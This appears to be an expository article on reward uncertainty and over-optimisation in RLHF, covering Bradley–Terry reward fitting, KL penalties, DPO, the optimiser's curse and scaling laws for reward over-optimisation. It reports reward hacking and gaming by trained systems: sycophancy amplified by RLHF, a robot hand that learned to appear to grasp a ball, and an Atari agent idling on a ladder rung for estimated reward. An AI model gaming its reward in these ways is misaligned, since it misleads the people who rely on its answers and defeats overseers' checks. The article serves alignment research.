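# Reward uncertainty and conservative optimisation: averaging, pessimism and their limits

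## How a reward is learned from human choices and then optimised

Reward uncertainty is what remains unknown about people's wishes after a machine-learning system has learned from a finite number of their judgements. Conservative optimisation means optimising cautiously because of this uncertainty, for instance by giving lower scores to behaviour whose value is in doubt. Both belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score, called the *reward*. The rule by which the system chooses what to do is its *policy*, written π. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates reward and policy with a thermostat. The reward is 1 while the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise, and the policy is the rule for switching the heater on or off at a given temperature.

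When the policy is a language model, π(y | x) is the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. The reward r(x, y) is one number for the whole answer.

A thermostat's designer can write the reward down directly, and chess is nearly as easy. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) assigns 1 to a won position, −1 to a lost one and 0 to all the others. No one knows how to write a function that scores answers to medical questions, so developers estimate it from human choices. They assume that there is a *true reward*, r*, which would score behaviour as the people concerned really value it, but which nobody observes directly.

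The modern procedure goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a program playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot, and picked the better clip of each pair. Each choice took three to five seconds, and about an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Applied to language models, the method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers now use it as one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Lambert places it beside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, such as mathematics. RLHF covers what those methods leave out, mainly style and subtler preferences that are hard to quantify.

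### Fitting a reward to choices

A reward is learned from a set of prompts, each with two answers and a record of which one a person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model's answer is "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4's answer is Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, with a recommendation to check a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

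To get from choices to rewards, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of preferring y to y′ depend only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two options with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen, while a lead of 1 gives the better option a 73% chance of being chosen and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, which estimates the chance that one player beats another from the gap between their ratings.

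The *reward model*, r̂, is usually a language model whose final layer the developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts its weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Equivalently, it minimises the loss

L(r̂) = − average of log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l))

over the dataset, where y_w is the answer the person chose and y_l the one they rejected. A pair that the model ranks correctly by 2 points adds about 0.13 to the sum being averaged, and a pair that it ranks wrongly by 2 points adds about 2.13. The outcome is a *point estimate*, a single best-fitting reward function with no record of how uncertain it is.

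Because the loss contains only differences between rewards, choices determine rewards only up to an added constant, which can differ between prompts. Scores of 1 and 3 for two answers predict the same choices as scores of 101 and 103. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only in this way. This ambiguity is harmless in the standard procedure but causes problems for some methods that subtract a penalty for uncertainty.

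### Optimising a policy against the fitted reward

The second step changes the language model so that its answers score higher under r̂. Developers rarely let it chase the score without restraint. They keep a copy of the model from before this step, the *reference policy* π_ref, and charge the new policy for moving away from it. The usual objective is to maximise

E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

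where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over those same answers. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the new policy puts weight on answers that the old one seldom gave. The coefficient β sets the price. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this KL penalty: it keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety.

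The objective has an exact solution. Dividing it by β and changing its sign turns it into the average of log(π / π_ref) − r̂/β, which the policy should now make as small as possible. The reward term can then go inside the logarithm, as the factor exp(r̂/β) multiplying π_ref. Apart from a term that does not depend on π, the result is the divergence between π and the distribution

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r̂(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

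where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. A divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions are identical, so this distribution is the optimal policy. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which is why the free constant does no harm here.

Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often and the reward model scores the first 1 point higher. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives the first answer 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, it does so more than 99.99% of the time. A small β thus turns a modest difference in estimated reward into a near-certain choice, even if the estimate is wrong.

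No one computes this policy directly for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Developers approximate it with reinforcement learning, often using proximal policy optimisation, which limits how far each update can move the policy. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models dropped the penalty as training runs grew longer and the reward, by then mostly an automatic check of the answer, became less prone to *over-optimisation*. Over-optimisation means raising the estimated reward until the true reward levels off or falls.

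*Best-of-n* gets a similar effect with no further training. The model draws n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the top one. A larger n means harder optimisation, which researchers often measure as the divergence from the reference policy, using the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. This gives about 1.8 for n = 16. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the formula with exact values and finds that the real divergence levels off as n grows when there are few possible answers. With ten equally likely answers, for example, the real divergence can never exceed log 10, or about 2.3, but the formula gives a higher value from n = 27 onwards.

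### Label noise, epistemic uncertainty and the posterior

The PRISM comparison alone does little to show which reward function is right, because GPT-4's answer was correct but also longer and more guarded. Suppose there are only two candidate reward functions. One gives 2 points to a correct answer and none to a wrong one. The other gives 2 points to a long answer and none to a short one. Both score GPT-4's answer 2 points higher than the alternative, so both give the recorded choice a probability of 88%. If the two functions were equally likely before the comparison, they are equally likely after it, and a thousand more comparisons of long correct answers with short wrong ones would not change that.

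This example involves two kinds of uncertainty. The person would pick the lower-scoring answer 12% of the time, so even someone who knew the right function could not predict every choice. This is *label noise*, or aleatoric uncertainty, and more data does not reduce it. Not knowing which function is right is *epistemic uncertainty*, which the right data would remove.

A comparison between a short correct answer and a long wrong one would help distinguish the two reward functions. Suppose a person picks the short correct answer, a choice that had a probability of 88% under the correctness function and 12% under the length function. If the two functions were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule now gives them probabilities of 88% and 12%. A second choice of the same kind moves these to about 98% and 2%. These weights are a *posterior*, a probability distribution over reward functions that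 has been updated on the preference data. Real posteriors cover far more than two candidates, but the same principle applies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the reward as a draw from such a distribution, given the preference data, the human or institutional context and the setting in which the system will run.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that report their own uncertainty, separates the two kinds of uncertainty numerically with a standard identity: the total variance of a predicted choice is the variance between the candidates' predictions, which is epistemic, plus the average variance within each candidate, which is label noise. When the two functions are still equally probable, the overall prediction for the short correct answer against the long wrong one is even odds, with a variance of 0.25, of which 0.145 is epistemic and 0.105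 is label noise. For the original PRISM pair, the epistemic part is zero because the candidates agree. A single reward model that scored the short correct answer and the long wrong one equally would also predict even odds, but all 0.25 would count as label noise, and its output would give no sign that another comparison was worth making.

Modellers must choose how much noise to assume in human answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap in reward widens. Christiano and colleagues thought human raters would still make some mistakes when the gap was large, so they assumed that 10% of answers were random regardless of the gap.

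### Where the procedure drops the uncertainty

The loss from the first step does not distinguish the correctness function from the length function, so training might end at either one or at a blend of the two, depending on details such as the network's starting weights. If it ends at the length function, the second step receives a reward of 2 for a long wrong answer, the same as for a long correct one. A thousand comparisons support the score for the long correct answer and none support the other, but the optimiser receives both scores without error bars.

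*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) attributes the reward model's inability to represent uncertainty to its deterministic network, which maps each answer to a single internal representation, in effect placing all the probability on one point. The paper instead treats the representation as a random variable to capture ambiguity in people's choices, and the final layer's weights as random variables to capture uncertainty due to the model's limited knowledge.

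The standard pipeline does not compute error bars for the learned reward, although they are available in principle. Liu and colleagues set out the classical theory for the case in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features. As comparisons accumulate, the errors in the fitted weights approach a normal distribution, from which a statistician can compute a confidence interval for the difference in reward between two answers. They add that people differ, that developers often choose later comparisons based on earlier ones, and that the model may be wrong. A trustworthy interval would have to account for all three.

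The 2017 procedure used a measure of uncertainty to choose which comparisons to show people, but not to train the policy. Christiano and colleagues trained an *ensemble*, several reward models fitted to different random resamplings of the same comparisons. They sent a human the pairs of clips for which the models disagreed most about which clip a person would prefer. (They called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it made performance worse.) To train the policy, they normalised the models' outputs and averaged them into one reward.

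Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, reduce the problem to a choice between two answers. The first has a very slightly higher estimated reward, but the estimate is far less certain. They consider the second answer more reasonable and object that the standard procedure would choose the first. With a KL penalty of strength β, the procedure only raises the odds of the first answer over the second, by a factor of exp(ε/β) for a reward gap of ε. But that factor doesn't depend on how certain either estimate is, so their objection still holds. Whether a system should prefer the more certain answer is disputed.

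Merging the two steps does not bring the uncertainty back. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, starts from the formula for the optimal policy and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when this expression goes into the Bradley–Terry model, leaving a loss that contains only the policy, the reference policy and the recorded choices. Developers can minimise this loss directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The ratio of the two policies' probabilities still implicitly defines a reward function, which is still a point estimate. In the example of the two presidents, DPO would produce the same tie between correctness and length, and would also resolve it without any sign that there had been one.

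Even when the first step supplies a distribution over rewards, the optimisation step still has to make use of it. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this on a small artificial task with several reward functions that have unequal weights and sometimes disagree. Ordinary training with little added randomness converged on the functions with the most weight. With more randomness, the policy covered more of the functions, but it also spread probability over actions that were poor under every function.

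Researchers have proposed four main approaches to the second step, optimisation. The first is to maximise the average reward over the posterior, and the second is to lower the reward wherever it is uncertain. The third is to stay close to behaviour that people already trust. The fourth is to keep representing the uncertainty while the system runs and ask people when that uncertainty matters.

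## Why optimising one estimated reward can produce extreme behaviour

A reward model can be accurate on average over the answers that people compared and still be badly wrong about the answers it scores highest. Optimisation makes high-scoring answers common, including those that score highly by mistake. Several mechanisms contribute to this problem, and they differ in how much harm they do and whether more data would help.

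### Choosing the highest score also selects errors

Decision analysts described the simplest mechanism before it became a concern in machine learning. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that when someone chooses the alternative with the highest estimated value, it tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if each estimate is right on average. This is because an alternative is more likely to rank first when the error in its estimate is positive. In their basic case, reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three alternatives all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85. Muehlhauser (2011) notes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* that it rises to about 2 with 30 alternatives.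 The disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, a finding that held after Smith and Winkler replaced some faulty simulation results in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).

A larger case is closer to best-of-n. Suppose that a reward model scores 1,000 answers to a prompt. The true rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model's scores add independent normal noise of the same variance, so the scores have variance 2. The highest of 1,000 normal draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the top score at 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for what such an answer is really worth. When both means are zero it reads

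E[r* | r̂] = r̂ · Var(r*) / (Var(r*) + Var(noise))

Here the fraction is one half, so the highest-scoring answer is worth about 2.3 on average, and the remaining 2.3 points of its score are luck. The best answer in the batch is worth about 3.2.

The chosen answer is worth less than its score, but still more than a random answer, which would be worth 0. The formula also implies that the true reward keeps rising with the score, however strong the selection. Someone who knew both variances could correct the overestimate by halving every score, which wouldn't change which answer is chosen.

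Choosing the highest-scoring answer does more damage when some answers are harder to score than others, because it favours those with the least reliable scores. Suppose that 500 of the answers are familiar, with a noise variance of 0.25, and 500 are unfamiliar, with a noise variance of 4. The top score averages about 3.4 in the familiar half and about 6.8 in the unfamiliar half, so the overall winner nearly always comes from the unfamiliar half. Only a fifth of its score is real, so it is worth about 1.4, while the top familiar answer would have been worth about 2.7.

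### Corners and omitted variables

The shape of the optimisation problem is a second reason for extreme behaviour. A policy that acts over many steps spends some fraction φ(s) of its time in each state s, and its average estimated reward is the sum of φ(s) · r̂(s) over all states, which is linear in the fractions. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, explain that the fractions a policy can achieve form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and sharp corners. A linear function on such a shape always reaches its maximum at a corner, and each corner corresponds to a policy that never randomises.

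Mixing courses of action therefore cannot raise estimated reward above that of the best one. If one course of action scores 5.01 per step and another scores 5.00, the optimum is to follow the first all the time. The same applies to a single prompt, where expected reward is linear in the probabilities of the answers and the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answer. A KL penalty makes the objective curved, which moves the optimum away from the corner. According to *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), Karwowski and colleagues used this geometry in 2024 to explain over-optimisation. In their account, the best policy for the estimated reward begins to differ from the best policy for the true reward once optimisation reaches a face of the polytope on which the two rewards disagree.

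Corner solutions are especially harmful when the reward leaves something out. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The philosopher Sven Neth quotes this in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a paper on when simplified objectives do harm.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of Russell's claim. In their model, the world has L attributes, and a person's utility (the true reward) rises with each of them. The machine's proxy objective includes fewer than L. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. If optimisation of the proxy converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest value. If one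 were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher. This argument holds for any continuous proxy, linear or not, that increases with each attribute it includes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best balance is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy is the sum of the first two and no attribute can go below zero, optimisation ends with about 7.1 of each of those two and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. It eventually dropped below its starting level whichever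 two attributes they put into the proxy.

Neth objects to the condition under which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call such optimisation arbitrarily costly. Their theorem requires the lowest possible value of some unmentioned attribute to be low enough, and in a given case it may not be. In Neth's example, utility is x + y, where x and y are features that cannot fall below zero and must satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. A machine that maximises x alone ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0, with a utility of about 4.25. That is worse than a starting point of (3, 3), where utility is 6, but better than a starting point of (2, 2), where it is 4. The condition also excludes any utility function with a lower limit, although optimisation could clearly do harm even if there were a limit to how bad things could get.

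Neth proposes a condition about the starting point instead. If a feature the proxy omits is currently above its minimum, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present, then fully optimising the proxy must leave things worse than they are now. This seems the better account, because in a particular case one can ask whether losing the feature altogether would outweigh any possible gain in the others. Like the original theorem, it describes only where optimisation ends, not how quickly things go wrong.

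### A small error can switch the optimum

Corners have another consequence. As the estimated reward changes slightly, the optimal policy usually stays exactly where it is, and then at some point it jumps to a different corner. Marklund and colleagues show how bad the jump can be with an example that has only three states:

- a *common state*, with a reward of 0;
- an *instrumental goal*, with a reward of −1, which is unpleasant but leads somewhere good;
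- a *terminal goal*, with a large reward M.

In each state the machine can move or stay. A move from the common state reaches the instrumental goal with only a small probability ε. A move from the instrumental goal leads to the terminal goal, after which the machine always returns to the common state. The best policy is to keep moving, which earns a long-run average of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step.

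Suppose the estimated reward is correct except at the instrumental goal, where it is M/20 instead of −1. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the averages are as follows.

| Policy | True reward per step | Estimated reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Keep moving | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Move to the instrumental goal and stay there | −1 | 5 |

The policy with the highest estimated reward is the worst possible policy. The terminal goal is worth far more than the instrumental goal under both rewards, but the machine can reach the terminal goal less than 1% of the time, while it can stay at the instrumental goal forever.

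A much smaller error of 2 points, on a scale that runs from −1 to 100, would have the same effect. With these numbers, any estimate for the instrumental goal between −1 and 0.99 produces the best policy, and any estimate above 0.99 produces the worst. A developer who measured the reward model's average accuracy would see little difference between an estimate of 0.98 and one of 1.00.

Errors of this kind are likely because people judge a short clip partly by what they expect to happen after it ends. They may prefer a clip that ends at the instrumental goal because good things usually follow. The standard procedure assumes that their choice depends only on rewards inside the clip, so it credits the instrumental goal itself with the rewards people expected later. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons between single steps from the same state, the fitted reward equals the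 long-run value of each state, apart from an added constant. In the example above, the fitted rewards would be 0, about 97 and about 99. Staying at the instrumental goal would then look almost as good as staying at the terminal goal.

Something similar happened in 2018, when Ibarz and colleagues trained programs on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to get past a ladder to fetch a key. According to Marklund and colleagues, the program climbed to the top rung and stayed there, collecting estimated reward. They caution that their theorem covers only the three-state example, and that learned rewards in real environments are unlikely to mix reward and value in exactly the way their definition requires. But the game has the two features that make the example fragile, because the program cannot revisit the rewarding state and can stay indefinitely in a state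 that leads there.

### Unanimous choices and gaps without limit

A fitted reward can rank answers correctly but still get the size of the gap between their rewards wrong. Suppose that people compare answers A and B three times and choose A every time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this result is σ(g)³, where g is A's reward minus B's. This probability keeps rising towards 1 as g grows, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of g is infinite.

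Yet three choices are weak evidence. If people were evenly divided between A and B, they would produce three choices for the same answer, A, one time in eight. A prior distribution brings this weakness back into the estimate. Suppose that, before seeing any choices, the modeller gives each answer's reward a normal distribution with variance 1, which makes the variance of the gap 2. The most probable gap after three wins in three is the value that maximises

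3 log σ(g) − g²/4

Setting the derivative to zero gives g = 6/(1 + e^g), and the solution is about 1.3. At that gap, people would choose A 78% of the time. After 30 wins in 30, the same calculation gives a gap of about 3.0, and people would choose A 95% of the time. The maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish three choices from thirty.

The divergence occurs in full when every reward is a separate free number, as in the tabular version of the method that Van Roy uses for teaching. In a neural network, the gaps stay finite because answers share weights and developers stop training after a limited time, often after a single pass through the data. But the size of a gap may then depend as much on how long training lasted as on what people chose. Most pairs in a preference dataset are compared only once, so nearly every pair is unanimous.

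Exaggerated reward gaps matter because their size determines how far the optimiser shifts the odds. With a KL penalty at β = 1, a gap of 1.3 multiplies the odds of A over B by about 3.7, while a gap of 10 multiplies them by about 22,000.

### Rare answers with very high scores

Average scores can be a poor guide to what strong optimisation will do. For example, a prompt might contain a false belief. Half of a model's answers correct it and score 1 each. The other half agree with it, and 99% of these score 0, but 1% are so charming that they score 6. On average, agreement scores 0.06 and correction scores 1, so the reward model seems to favour correction.

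Best-of-n gives the following results:

| n | Share of selected answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

With ten draws, the charming answers rarely appear and selection removes most of the agreement, so someone who tested the system at n = 10 would conclude that optimisation fixes the problem. With a thousand draws, at least one charming answer will almost certainly appear and be selected.

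Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this effect for sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief. They prove that, for a policy with a KL penalty, agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(r̂/β) is higher among agreeing answers than among correcting ones. When β is large, this amounts to comparing average rewards. As β shrinks, the top scores get more weight, and a few rare answers can reverse the comparison. The size of the shift also depends on how divided the reference policy is between agreeing and correcting. If it hardly ever agrees with the false belief, there is little to amplify. Their experiments found that the average reward was already higher for agreement on a substantial share of benchmark prompts, so sycophancy could grow even under weak optimisation.

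The harm done by very high scores depends on how the errors are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed from heavy-tailed errors. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed. Incomes and city sizes are familiar examples of heavy-tailed quantities.

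Kwa and colleagues suppose that the estimated reward is the sum of the true reward and an independent error, and that the optimiser keeps only answers whose estimated reward exceeds some threshold. If the error's tail is light enough and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward of the selected answers grows without limit as the threshold rises. But if the error is heavy-tailed, and clearly more so than the true reward, that average returns to what it was without selection. Almost every very high score then comes from an enormous error on an ordinary answer. The real share of an extreme score approaches zero, whereas half of each extra point was real in the earlier case of 1,000 answers. A KL penalty does not rule this out, because a policy can raise its average score greatly by giving a few extreme answers slightly more often.

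The evidence so far on whether actual reward models have heavy-tailed errors is mildly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 answers from a chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed. Tests on random strings of text gave a similar result for a smaller reward model and an ambiguous one for Starling. They also searched directly for text that Starling would score highly. The best they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's own answers, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of more than 13 and raised the average score by only about 0.02. However, these tests examined the models' scores and not their errors, which nobody could observe, and the models are small by present standards. The favourable result also requires the errors to be independent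 of the true reward, and Kwa and colleagues say they probably are not.

### How far optimisation can go before the true reward falls

These arguments don't establish when over-optimisation begins in a real language model. Measuring that directly would require people to judge a huge number of answers at every stage of training. To avoid that expense, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the people in 2022 with a *gold reward model*, a 6-billion-parameter model that other OpenAI researchers had trained on human choices. They treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, and kept back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, with no KL penalty in most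 runs, and tracked the gold score.

The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy's score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data. The first curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose its form from experiments with n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it with n up to 60,000. The second curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). It is less reliable near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

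Larger proxies and more data both allowed more optimisation before the gold score declined. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it was better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller policy's.

Random noise of the kind in the 1,000-answer example cannot explain the decline by itself, because under the formula given there it would have reduced the gains but never turned them into losses. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in those data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

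*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. Quality was measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the new policy's answers. The curve's error was half that of a parabola in the divergence itself, although a parabola in d did about as well. This is good evidence that over-optimisation doesn't require an explicit reward model, but weaker evidence for the particular formula.

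Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues found one in September 2026. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they measured the best gold score that best-of-n could reach with n up to 8,192. The peak gain grew roughly in line with √(log M). For the two larger proxies, given noise-free labels, this rule fitted significantly better than the alternatives. For the smallest, it was indistinguishable from growth in line with log M. Returns diminish steeply under either rule. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

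Their theory treats optimisation as picking the best of many random draws with only people's comparisons as a guide. If the true rewards of different answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation s, then no method of learning from M comparisons can gain more than

s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of all answers that would suit a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of m normal draws lies no more than about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation has no information left to use. Developers should therefore let the permitted divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The experiments do not yet establish this for human judges or for policies trained by reinforcement learning, as Aouad and colleagues acknowledge.

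For much more capable systems, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a fixed reward function must reveal about people's preferences before it is safe to maximise. They define a catastrophe as a result below some safety threshold v, which lies between what an untrained policy would achieve and what comes of maximising a random reward function. If the rewards of different outcomes are independent, the information needed to stay above the threshold is at least

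(1/p) · D(v ‖ w) bits

Here p is the greatest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable system could bring about any one outcome. D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and w, where w is slightly above the average result of maximising a random reward. With v = 0.5, w = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. A choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so people would have to make at least 2.3 million such choices.

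The bound depends heavily on p. Marklund and colleagues allow for a system that generalises between similar outcomes, but argue that this helps little because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But if one broad class of outcomes were almost always attainable, such as leaving everything as it is, p would be close to 1 and the bound would fall to about 2 bits. The theorem therefore applies best to systems with no reliable way to do nothing. The same paper proves that even a little information about preferences can be useful if optimisation is weak enough, which agrees with the early, rising part of Gao's curves.

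### Errors that more of the same data would not reveal

More comparisons would reduce some of these errors. Scores become less noisy as people compare more answers of the same kind, and an infinite gap becomes finite once one person chooses the other answer.

Omitted variables are a different problem because more of the same data would not break the tie between correctness and length in the example of the two presidents. A posterior would at least represent the tie as uncertainty to act on.

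In the three-state example, the fitted reward predicts people's choices between single steps perfectly, so testing it on more comparisons of that kind would reveal no error. As the data grew, even a posterior built on the same assumption about how people choose would become nearly certain of the wrong function. Raters who like agreement cause a similar problem. Their choices favour sycophantic answers, so a reward model that learns this preference has learned its data correctly. Gao and colleagues note that their experiment leaves out all errors of this sort, because the gold model is correct by definition. As an example, they mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

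This limits what the proposed remedies can do. Averaging over a posterior, or lowering the reward where the posterior is wide, can correct only for uncertainty that the posterior represents. Staying close to trusted behaviour can help even when the reward model is confidently wrong, because nobody needs to know where the errors are. Asking people again helps if the questions are new, or if the system interprets the answers with a better account of why people choose as they do.

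## The first answer: maximise expected reward under a posterior

The simplest way to act on a posterior over reward functions is to choose the policy with the highest return on average. *Return* means the total reward a policy can expect. For a language model answering a prompt, it is the expected reward of the answer. For a policy that acts over many steps, it is the sum of the rewards along the way, usually with later rewards counting for less. If J(π, r) is the return of policy π under reward function r, and D is the preference data, the objective is to maximise

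E[J(π, r) | D]

where the average runs over the posterior.

In the example of the two presidents, one person chose a short correct answer over a long wrong one, which moved the posterior to 88% for the correctness function and 12% for the length function. A long correct answer has an average reward of 2, because both functions give it 2 points. A short correct answer averages 1.76, a long wrong one 0.24 and a short wrong one 0. The length function alone would score the two long answers equally, but averaging favours the correct one even when the two functions are equally likely, with an average of 2 points against 1 for the wrong one.

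The case for this objective comes from decision theory. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review, sets out the principle of maximum expected utility, under which one weights the utility of an act in each possible state of the world by that state's probability and chooses the act with the largest total. Here the state is the unknown true reward function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave the principle its first axiomatic justification by showing that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

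The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues more plainly that a decision rule should consider every outcome an act might have, instead of only the best, the worst or the most likely, and should give more weight to the more probable ones. Optimising a point estimate violates this principle because it considers one candidate function and ignores the rest, even if they are almost as plausible. *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility* (Boutilier, 2003) calls the averaged quantity "expected expected utility" because one expectation is over the results of a decision and the other is over the utility functions the user might have.

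### Averaging over rewards means optimising the mean reward

For a single prompt, the return under r is the sum over all answers of π(y | x) · r(x, y). The probabilities π(y | x) depend on the policy and not on which reward function is right, so averaging over the posterior affects only the second factor:

E[Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y) | D] = Σ π(y | x) · r̄(x, y), where r̄(x, y) = E[r(x, y) | D]

The function r̄ is the *posterior mean reward*, the average of the candidate functions weighted by their posterior probability. Maximising expected reward under a fixed posterior is therefore the same as maximising r̄.

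Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved the same for Markov decision processes, environments in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Their subject was inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour instead of from comparisons. For a fixed policy, the value of starting in state s is

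V(s, R) = w(s, π) · R

where R lists the reward of each state and w(s, π) lists the expected number of visits to each, with later visits discounted. The weights w don't depend on the reward, so the average of V is w(s, π) · E[R]. Suppose a policy makes 6 discounted visits to one state and 4 to another. Under a reward function that gives the two states 1 and 0, its return is 6, and under one that gives them 0 and 3, its return is 12. If the two functions are equally likely, the average return is 9. The mean reward function gives the states 0.5 and 1.5, and the return under it is also 9.

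A KL penalty changes nothing here, because it does not contain the reward. The optimal policy is still the reference policy multiplied by an exponential factor, with r̄ in place of r̂. So a developer who trains a hundred reward models, averages them and optimises the result is running the standard procedure with a different single reward function. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in the appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* that planning in expectation therefore ignores the uncertainty they had set out to infer. An answer that is certainly worth 1 gets the same score as one equally likely to be worth 101 or −99.

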